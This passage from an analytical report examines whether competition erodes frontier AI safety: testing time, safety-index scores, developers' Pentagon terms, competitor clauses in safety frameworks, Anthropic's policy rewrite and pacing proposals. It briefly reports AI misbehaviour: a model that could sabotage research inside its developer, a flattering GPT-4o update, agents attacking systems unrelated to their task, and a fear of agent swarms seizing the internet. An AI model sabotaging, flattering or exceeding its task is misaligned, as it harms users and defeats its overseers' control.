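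METR did not test GPT-5.5 directly. According to OpenAI, METR lacked the capacity and was already working on a longer assessment with the company. A shortage of qualified testers can therefore limit outside testing even when a developer is willing, so competition may not explain every gap in testing.

The Future of Life Institute also looked for reviews in which an independent expert checked whether a company's own safety tests were hard enough and whether the company interpreted the results correctly. It found none for any of the nine models.

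### Have tests become shorter?

The best-known evidence that competition shortens testing is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to evaluate new models, compared with months for earlier ones. In the report, people familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

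Both accounts could be true. Software can run thousands of test questions overnight, so a shorter schedule can include as many tests as a longer one. But testers also have to find out the most a model can do, by giving it tools, rewording requests or letting it make many attempts. Automation helps with this too, but people still have to think of new approaches, and they think of fewer in a week than in three months.

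OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that the longest any one outside tester had for testing was two to three weeks. That is longer than the "days" of 2025, but it does not show that the trend has reversed, because a typical tester may have had much less time. The institute did not ask how long the companies' own tests lasted, and that cannot be inferred from the time outsiders had.

The timing of safety tests matters as well as their length. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished only after the company had put its model into broad internal use. Meta said its outside tests finished before that stage, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not answer. Companies in a race have a reason to use a new model internally as early as possible, because it can help their engineers build the next one. But internal use can be dangerous even before the public has access.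 OpenAI acknowledged that a model that tended to sabotage research, had strong hacking skills and could work alone for long periods could plausibly succeed in such sabotage inside the company. It says it monitors its internal coding agents for this behaviour.

The institute's reviewers found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model they assessed. In these trials, researchers give people a dangerous task, such as planning steps towards a biological weapon, and compare those who have the model's help with those who do not. The trials are among the slowest tests, needing many participants and weeks of work, so a developer on a tight release schedule could easily skip them. But they are also expensive and ethically awkward, and a developer without rivals might skip them for those reasons.

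### Do permissive developers score lower on safety?

For its index, the Future of Life Institute had seven experts on AI research and governance grade the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, current harms and information sharing. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades in each area, then averaged the results across areas.

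The institute writes that competitive pressures "may reward profits over safety" and says it wants the index to counter them by affecting companies' reputations. Companies also earn credit on some indicators for cooperating with campaigners, including one for returning the institute's own questionnaire and another for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

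The next table lists the scores, out of 4.3, alongside what is known about each American developer's terms for the Pentagon. The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Grade for risk assessment, 2026 | Terms for the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | Refused two uses |
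| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | All lawful purposes, but keeps its own filters |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | Any lawful purpose, with adjustable filters, reportedly |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | All lawful applications, according to one analyst |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D- | All lawful uses, with no known limits |

The four companies that won Pentagon contracts in July 2025 rank in the same order on both measures. Anthropic is the most restrained and scores highest, followed by OpenAI, Google and xAI. If the measures were unrelated, the two rankings would match one time in 24. The match is suggestive, but the order of OpenAI and Google depends on unnamed sources, and Meta is hard to place. Its terms resemble xAI's, but it also gives away its models' weights, which arguably makes it the most permissive of the five.

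The three companies with top marks for restraint or retained controls also publish more about themselves, which could explain the pattern on its own. xAI discloses little about its tests, so reviewers mark it down, and little about its contract, so outsiders know of no limits in it. A careful but secretive company would look bad on both measures.

The evidence is also mixed for companies outside the American contest. Mistral, the French developer, earns 10–15% of its revenue from defense, and its chief executive disclaims responsibility for how military customers use its models. It scored lowest, at 0.33. DeepSeek has no Pentagon contract and presents itself as a research company, but it scored only 0.47. US officials accuse it of helping the Chinese military, and it has not responded.

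The Future of Life Institute added military use as an indicator in 2026, but this did little to build the correlation into the scores. The reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, the most restrained of the four contractors. They criticised it for "questionable military engagements", referring to its work for the Pentagon and the reported link to the strike on the school in Minab.

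Comparing each company's score with its own earlier score is a better test than a single ranking. OpenAI and Google both signed agreements for classified work between the two editions, and their scores fell by only 0.03 and 0.07. OpenAI's small drop lowered its grade from C+ to C, which exaggerates the change. Meta's score rose. xAI's fell by 0.52, but DeepSeek's fell by 0.55 without any such agreement, and xAI had stopped answering the questionnaire. The institute had also added two indicators and a new panel member, so small changes mean little. These results don't suggest that signing with the Pentagon made a company's general safety work worse.

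Other ratings cannot settle the question. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies' written safety frameworks, and the website AI Lab Watch has tracked their safety research. The Future of Life Institute used material from both groups in its own index, so agreement among the three would be weaker confirmation than agreement among three separate investigations.

### Which failures does competition fix?

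Economists have a more precise account of how competition affects safety, and in it the effect is not always in the same direction. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) divides accidents by who suffers them. In a product accident, the victim is a customer, such as a firm whose systems crash because an AI coding tool introduced a bug. In a non-product accident, the victim is a third party, such as a person whose bank is robbed by a model that escaped during testing. Trout also separates small, frequent harms from rare ones that cost more than $100 million.

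Competition can make products safer when customers notice the failures. Customers who can see that a product is unsafe will pay less for it or buy another, so the maker loses money even if nobody sues. Where customers can switch easily, companies may compete hard on safety, and in some economic models they even spend more on it than is worthwhile. A company with no close competitor risks losing fewer customers, so it may cut precautions to increase its profits.

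OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o in 2025 fits this half of the theory. Users complained that an update had made the model too flattering, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had used its mechanism for withdrawing a model worldwide. The company could learn from the complaints, without a regulator, that customers disliked the product.

The incentive weakens when customers cannot judge safety, and when safety research has a large upfront cost. Suppose a piece of research costs $100 million and makes a model worth one dollar more to each of 300 million users. A single company serving all 300 million would gain $300 million and do the research. Four equal rivals would each have 75 million users, so each would gain only $75 million and none would pay for it. If rivals could also copy the results, the company that paid would gain even less. Trout finds both problems in frontier AI, along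 with a race for market share that skews how developers spend their research money.

Outsiders are not customers and cannot stop buying from a careless developer, so they depend mostly on the courts. But a court cannot collect more than a company owns. For example, a developer worth $50 billion might have a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage. A precaution that halves this chance saves society $250 million on average, but it saves the developer only $25 million, because bankruptcy caps its loss. If the precaution costs $100 million, it is worthwhile for society but loses money for the developer's shareholders. Studies of environmental damage that Trout cites found strong evidence that companies take less care when they could not pay for an accident, and that compulsory insurance can reduce this problem.

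A company also ignores part of the damage its accident would do to rivals. Trout compares this with Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a partial meltdown in 1979 hurt the reputation of the whole industry.

Trout argues that a specialised insurer covering several large developers could correct some of this by charging careless ones more and paying for shared research. Car insurers similarly joined together to fund crash tests and safety research. Trout works for a company that insures AI. The company did not fund Trout's research but would benefit from its conclusion.

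Applied to the Pentagon's orders, the theory predicts that competing developers will improve what officers notice and neglect what they don't. An officer who can switch between Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok on one platform will quickly abandon a model that invents facts. But when an analyst asks where twelve named Americans went last month, the analyst is the customer and the twelve are outsiders, so competition gives developers a reason to make the summary accurate but none to make the model refuse. In this market a refusal counts as a defect, as the disputed contract wording about "minimal refusal rates" shows.

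Developers' tests fit the theory only in part. It implies that developers should neglect rare disasters that would mostly harm outsiders, yet the leading companies' formal tests concentrate on those disasters. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all test whether their models can help with weapons or hacking. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that the definition of danger was too narrow and left out harms already happening, "including death". Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged. So some developers spend money on dangers that the market gives them little reason to address, while serious harm still reaches their own customers. Leaders' beliefs about catastrophe probably explain part of this, and laws such as California's SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, may explain more. The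 theory may still be right that developers spend too little on preventing rare disasters, but it does not explain their priorities.

### What 272 experts judged

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their ratings.

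One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", defined as developers or states racing to build and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". Experts estimated the harm it would do by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. Their average rating was 3.49 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), tied for the highest of the 24 risks. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 16.6%, compared with 21.5% for AI systems that have dangerous capabilities.

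"Catastrophic" covered outcomes as different as more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, and civilisation-scale damage to democracy. A stock market crash could pass the financial threshold without hurting anyone. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind, and describe the percentages as summaries of belief rather than measured frequencies.

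The margin around the 16.6% runs from 12.0% to 21.6%. It shows how precisely the study estimated the experts' average, and individual estimates could vary much more. Across the 24 risks, the experts gave substantial probability to both catastrophic and moderate harm, which the researchers interpreted as uncertainty more about how severe the harm would be than about whether it would occur. Two experts can both call competition a serious risk even if one expects it to cause a string of faulty products and the other expects a mass-casualty attack.

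The experts estimated that even with pragmatic safeguards, every risk would have more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophe, and five would have more than a 10% chance. Competitive dynamics was not among those five, so its estimated chance must have fallen to between 5% and 10%. On this view, competition is among the gravest risks, but pragmatic safeguards could reduce it.

The study is weak evidence on the narrower question of safety budgets. Its definition already states that racing makes unsafe releases more likely, so experts rated how harmful that would be and did not have to say whether it happens. Their judgments also overlap with other evidence, because Trout and Han, who helped run the experiment on racing for £2, co-wrote the study, and many of its co-authors served on the panel.

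### How far does the evidence show cause?

Differences in safety between companies are weak evidence about the effect of competition, because the companies share a market. Anthropic and xAI compete for many of the same customers and engineers, yet Anthropic's safety score is four times as high. Something other than this shared pressure must explain the gap, and leadership is the obvious candidate. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI wanting a more cautious company, while Future of Life Institute reviewers say that Mistral's leaders play down the risks of frontier AI. But competition could still have lowered every company's safety efforts, including Anthropic's, and a ranking would not measure that effect.

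Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the index's seven reviewers, said that "the capabilities race has become more extreme" and that companies had backed away from earlier promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported that four leading developers had weakened their pledges to pause. However, a company can weaken a promise without cutting its tests, so the retreat is better evidence of what developers will commit to in writing than of what they spend on safety.

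Safety spending could also rise in dollars while falling as a share of total spending. Suppose a developer triples its safety budget from $100 million to $300 million while its total spending grows from $1 billion to $6 billion. The safety budget's share falls from 10% to 5%. Which measure matters depends on the kind of safety work. A method for detecting deception in one model may work on the next ten, so spending more on such research improves safety whatever else the company spends. But every new model and every new ability needs its own tests, so a testing budget that grows more slowly than the company's products will leave more of them untested. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, so its safety budget could have grown severalfold and still shrunk as a share of revenue.

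Laws make it harder to judge the effect of competition by comparing safety work over time. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European regulatory deadlines approached. If regulation increases safety work while competition reduces it, the total may barely change, and an observer could wrongly conclude that neither has any effect.

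The 2025 reports about OpenAI remain the most direct evidence that competition reduces testing, because they describe a change within one company that people familiar with its testing attributed to competition. However, the reports come from one newspaper and cover one developer, and OpenAI gave a different explanation. Competition has probably shortened some tests and shifted effort towards failures that customers can see. It is much less certain that developers do less safety work overall than they would without rivals, because a company with no competitors would have more time to test its models but less reason to please anyone by testing them.

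## How do rivals affect decisions to release or pause?

A safety test helps only if the developer acts on a bad result by fixing the model, restricting it or holding it back. Developers publish rules, called safety frameworks, for when they will do this and which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all taken competitors into account in these rules.

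### When a rival releases a less protected model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" ability in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability also needs them during development. If another frontier developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of ability.

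OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay "more protective than the other AI developer" and share evidence that it is doing so. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The clause makes sense for misuse, although Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it when it was new. Someone who wants help with a pathogen will look for the least protected model that is good enough. Once that model is public, strict filters on ChatGPT stop few attackers and still turn away biologists with legitimate questions. This reasoning is much weaker for a model that might cause harm on its own, such as by sabotaging its developer's research, because a rival's model doesn't make it any less dangerous.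 OpenAI's clause covers self-improvement on the same terms as biology, so only the condition about overall risk guards against applying the misuse reasoning to such a model.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, recommends whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The group considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments". Another developer's careless release could therefore make OpenAI's existing plans look sufficient. The clause's special conditions would not apply, because OpenAI would not have lowered any requirement.

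Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), Google considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models when it decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if similar models "have few mitigations". It does not list this factor for models that could automate AI research, which seems right for the reason given above. But for both risks, it may accept security against theft that only matches what others apply to similar models.

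Meta and xAI also have frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed both among twelve developers with such policies when Anthropic's 2025 version was still current. A company with a framework can still become another developer's reason for an exception, because OpenAI and Google look at how well a rival's model is protected in practice. xAI may be more likely than most to become that reason, because it named no outside testers for Grok 4.1.

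### How two such clauses could lower each other

Suppose developers A and B both adopt OpenAI's clause, and A's safeguards score 80 out of 100 while B's score 70. If A decides that B's safeguards are not comparable, the clause lets A lower its score to 71. The process then stops, because A's safeguards are still stronger than B's and B has no grounds for lowering its own.

The result is worse if each developer underrates the other, which is quite likely because engineers know their own filters in detail and see a rival's only from outside. Suppose B is at 70 and each underrates the other by 5 points. A thinks B is at 65 and drops to 66, which is already below B. B then thinks A is at 61 and drops to 62. A drops to 58, and B to 54. After these four moves, both are far below where the weaker one started, and each believes it is the more careful of the two.

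OpenAI's other conditions could interrupt this. If A and B shared good evidence about their safeguards, they would stop underrating each other. Each would also have to judge that its change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, though a series of small cuts could add up to a meaningful increase even if each cut passed that test. Google's passage on misuse does not require it to keep stronger safeguards than the weaker model has, so a developer in A's position could go straight to 70, or lower, if it judged the remaining risk acceptable.

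A third developer at 20 would do more damage than any misjudgment between A and B, because both could then drop to just above 20 without breaking the rule about staying ahead. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this.

### Anthropic's policy before and after February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready before a model reached the next level of danger. But a footnote let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to act.

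Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy on 24 February 2026. The version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other developers from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The rewrite made this dependence on other developers, previously an exception in a footnote, the basis of the policy.

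Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the danger depends on what all developers do. It said that if a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan had given Time much the same reason. Semafor reported that a board member defended the change as an alternative to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Semafor also reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

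Anthropic also writes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed its rule because of what it expected rivals to do. Its claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe is stronger than Gan's race model supports, since in that model the risk still falls when one developer nearly stops. A pause would backfire only if Anthropic were much more careful than its rivals or its safety research protected everyone. Anthropic may well believe both, but outsiders can't easily verify either.

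The company still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** It will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **Every competitor at that level has strong safeguards.** It will wait until its own are at least as good.

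The first promise resembles the result in Armstrong's model, where a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. The second requires Anthropic to do more when rivals are careful, the reverse of OpenAI's clause, which lets OpenAI do less when rivals are careless.

Neither promise fits the end of 2026 well. Anthropic and Google had each held first place on the same index within three weeks, with OpenAI close behind, so nobody had an obvious lead. A single careless competitor at the relevant level would cancel the second promise. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and in April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks best. It always had that freedom, and the old commitment was valuable because it prevented Anthropic from choosing to continue.

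The new policy sets stricter procedures. If the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic partly justifies going ahead by citing other developers' models, it must compare its models' abilities and safeguards with theirs and explain how this affected its decision. If this justification plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide.

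| Developer | What about rivals matters | Who judges | Effect | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | One builds or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Internal safety group, then leadership | May lower its requirements | Must stay more protective than the rival, with no meaningful rise in overall risk |
| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Similar public models have few safeguards | Google's internal governance bodies | May count its own added misuse risk as low | Remaining risk must be "acceptable" |
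| Anthropic (July 2026) | They are far behind, or all have strong safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes the board and trust | Must delay until its safeguards are good enough | Its own plans, such as keeping its current level of protection against biological misuse |

Anthropic let rivals affect when it would pause, but not which military uses it would accept. Amodei met Hegseth on the day the company published the revision, and two days later Amodei refused to drop Anthropic's two military limits.

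### The critics' case and Anthropic's reply

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated the revision as a matter of trust because Anthropic had abandoned several commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks it was a mistake to make such specific commitments. He may be right about the policy, but that does not help people who joined, funded or defended Anthropic because of those commitments. Abandoning them also makes Anthropic's future promises less credible, since outsiders now know that it may revise a commitment when keeping it starts to look burdensome.

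The most prominent attack came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first". The statement also alleges that the company uses "safety branding" to win over investors, staff and the public, has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and lobbies for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the center's announcement specifically mentioned the dropped commitments to pause.

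More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) in the center's newsletter. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Lee Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who both fear catastrophe from AI, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

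Such a broad coalition shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but not that the signers want the old policy back. Verdon presumably does not want anyone to pause. Some signers also have business interests in AI, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

The word "quietly" is unfair, at least about the February revision, which Anthropic announced on its website and an executive explained to Time. The charge of racing is harder to dismiss. Constantin reports that, according to the center, Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning the public about it. Anthropic's defence is that a careful company should be at the front. Anyone who rejects that argument will find the February revision worse than hypocritical, because it removed the main published limit on what the argument could justify.

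OpenAI and Google had also written rules that take rivals into account, and the statement acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. It singles out Anthropic because Anthropic presents itself as the safety company. That is a reasonable complaint about honesty, but it does not show that Anthropic's models are more dangerous than its rivals'.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed". Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic in September over safety concerns, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day of the share sale.

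Anthropic has publicly answered such criticism in general terms. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to "make safety something on which AI companies compete" and remained true to its vision. Some evidence supports this. Anthropic published its policy in 2023, other developers followed with their own, and GovAI says such frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But companies can copy weaker rules just as easily. OpenAI published its competitor clause ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, but Anthropic's old footnote predates both, so it is hard to say who influenced whom.

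### Launches close to a rival's

In autumn 2026, the leading developers released models in quick succession. Google made Gemini 4 Carbon available to selected users by 28 October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November, and Google followed with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026).

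Google's launch of Neon just after OpenAI launched Astra is weak evidence that Google was responding to OpenAI, because a company that releases a model about every two weeks will nearly always have one within a week of any rival's launch, even if it ignores the rival. The pace of releases is better evidence of competition than any one date, but a fast pace can have other causes. Artificial Analysis found that Neon matched two of Anthropic's models as a coding agent at about half the cost per task, so Google may have wanted to serve customers who found the best models too expensive. Competing on price is still competition, but it gives a developer less reason to skip a safety test than racing to be first with a dangerous ability does.

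There is better evidence for an earlier case. Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, and about two weeks later Altman reportedly declared a "code red" at OpenAI, telling staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the extra resources had helped but were not the reason for the release date. Competition from Google clearly changed what OpenAI's staff worked on, but it is unknown whether it also shortened the safety tests.

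### Models that developers held back

Developers have sometimes delayed releases despite close competition. In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight model in years, saying the company needed more time for safety tests because it could not take the weights back once they were public. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks after the planned date. Chinese developers were releasing strong open models at the time, so the delay put OpenAI at some competitive disadvantage, though it was short.

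In April 2026, Anthropic revealed a more important model, Mythos, but held it and similar models back from the public, partly because the company said Mythos was extremely good at getting around cybersecurity defences, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported for Fortune. On 9 June, Anthropic released a version that quietly downgraded certain requests, then changed course after users criticised it for not telling them.

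Two months is a long time when rivals release models every few weeks, so this is the clearest recent case of a developer holding back a release. But Anthropic still benefited from the model. A few outside customers could use it through a limited research programme, the National Security Agency reportedly used it too, and Anthropic's own engineers could presumably learn from it. Announcing a model while withholding it also advertises the company's technical lead. A partial release like this sets a developer back much less than a pause in development, which would also delay the next model.

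*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that Anthropic failed to follow its own new policy. Under the February version, some internal uses of a much riskier model required Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days. The author thinks the research programme may have counted as a public release, which would have required an analysis immediately. The argument depends on how one reads "public", and Anthropic revised its rules on such updates in May. If the author is right, Anthropic was careful about who could use Mythos but less careful about the reporting that was supposed to replace its old commitment to pause.

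Google's limited release of Gemini 4 Carbon is harder to interpret because three possible reasons for restricting a model would look the same from outside. The developer may not have finished testing, may lack the computing power to serve everyone, or may want a high ranking before the product is ready.

### Rivals, readiness, demand and cost

Rivals have most clearly affected what developers promise. OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly cite competitors' conduct as the reason for their clauses, and Google considers competitors' safeguards when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Anthropic changed its written policy before the situation it feared had arisen, so expecting careless rivals was enough to prompt the change.

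The evidence is weaker for individual releases. Rivals probably affected OpenAI's priorities in December 2025 and the general pace of autumn 2026, but a developer may also release a model because it is ready, because customers want a cheaper one, or because the developer now has enough computing power to run it. Companies have not published the records needed to separate these causes: the release date planned before a rival's launch, the reasons staff gave for any change, and a list of tests the company shortened or dropped.

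Developers that held a model back mostly cited its dangers, and competition seems to have limited how long they waited. Anthropic released the first Claude only after its lead over rivals had narrowed, and its current policy requires it to wait only while it has a lead. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it released Mythos when it did because its safeguards had improved or because rivals were catching up. If the safeguards were ready in June, rivals may have made no difference. If they were not, the two-month delay is roughly how long Anthropic thought it could wait.

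## Could a rule for all developers remove the penalty for restraint?

Rivals can take a restrained developer's business, or its lead, only because they may do what it refuses to do. A common rule would bind all of them. One kind of rule would limit what the government may do with AI, whichever company supplies it. Another would limit how fast developers advance, or require certain tests and safeguards before they do. By December 2026, members of Congress had drafted three serious bills on speed and safety. They had made less progress on military uses, which Anthropic and the Pentagon had fought over.

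### A law on military uses

A statute would change every any-lawful-use clause at once, because these clauses permit whatever the law permits. Suppose Congress barred defense agencies from analysing purchased location data about Americans without a warrant. An analyst who had no warrant and asked a model to work out from that data where twelve named Americans went last month would be breaking the law, so the request would fall outside xAI's terms as well as OpenAI's. The Pentagon could not avoid the ban by changing suppliers, and a developer whose filter blocked the request would no longer be refusing its customer a lawful use.

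At present "lawful" covers a great deal. Warren pointed out in her July letter to Hegseth that no law forbids the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, and that it regularly acquires large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. She asked him to say by 20 July whether the Pentagon planned to change its directive on autonomous weapons, whether it used AI to choose targets, and whether the May contracts allowed incidental surveillance. A senator cannot compel an answer by letter, and the Pentagon had given Congress almost no details in response to earlier requests. But Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their committees will be able to subpoena the contracts.

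The annual defense bill is the most likely route for limits on military AI, because Congress passes one every year. In April, Axios described Congress as far from passing such limits, though advocacy groups hoped to add them to the bill over the summer. Liang reported that a Senate panel later approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but the panel's approval does not make them law. The Washington Sun reported in December 2026 that Congress was still considering chip controls for the bill (*Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*).

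Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to adopt its five-second rule and to verify AI systems before the Pentagon awards contracts for them. The Iran war suggests the five-second rule would achieve little for planned strikes. At Maven's pace of 1,000 targets in 24 hours, even a single officer approving them all would have had about 86 seconds for each. The rule could matter for faster systems, such as those that shoot at incoming drones. It would not stop an officer from approving a target based on outdated intelligence, as reportedly happened at Minab.

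Amodei has also asked for laws on how AI is used. According to Fudan University's summary of his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wants stronger privacy protections and restrictions on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. The limit on these weapons that Anthropic demanded from the Pentagon was broader because it also covered wars abroad.

The Pentagon could instead write the same limits into every supplier's contract, as OpenAI asked it to do. This would be quicker than a statute and need no vote. But Hegseth's order of January 2026 required the opposite, and the Pentagon could remove the limits whenever it liked.

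The president could also veto any statute. Londono (2026) wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that many members of the new Congress want strict AI rules but that a bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light ones. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so the Democrats would need many Republican votes. A narrow ban on tracking Americans with purchased data may have the best chance, because members of both parties have objected to the practice.

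### Rules on speed and safety

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, who had defended Anthropic's February decision to weaken its promise to pause. The letter doesn't commit anyone to slowing down, but it shows that people inside rival companies recognise the problem that race models describe.

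Amodei called for an actual slowdown in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. His plan had three steps:

1. Companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee.
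2. Developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on speed.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call, but a developer gives up much less by supporting a rule that would also bind its rivals than by slowing down on its own.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a dangerous model's release or internal use. Developers could not use a significantly stronger model to help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version by itself and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Amodei calls the 14-day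 version a first small step, but the difference between 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90 gives a rough idea of how much restraint a leading developer is willing to try alone.

Critics doubt that either period is long enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland estimated for the AI Futures Project that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day version would postpone it by about two weeks, and Anthropic's pretraining delay would hold back dangerous abilities by only two or three days. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and the two-month estimate assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compared the 14-day offer to slowing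 a car from 90 to 85 km/h near a cliff in thick fog.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from today's models. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years. If Lifland is right, a 60-day wait is useful mostly as practice for a longer one.

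Three bills would turn parts of this into law, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explained. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models improve.
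- **The MONITOR Act** would require a licence before release.
- **The revised FRONTIER Act** would set no binding federal safety standards.

Most of SAFE would take effect only 18 months after passage. Even if Congress had passed it by January 2027, those provisions would not apply until July 2028, well after the period in which Amodei feared a dangerous swarm. However, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

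### Two voluntary agreements

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of protection: controls on each model, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

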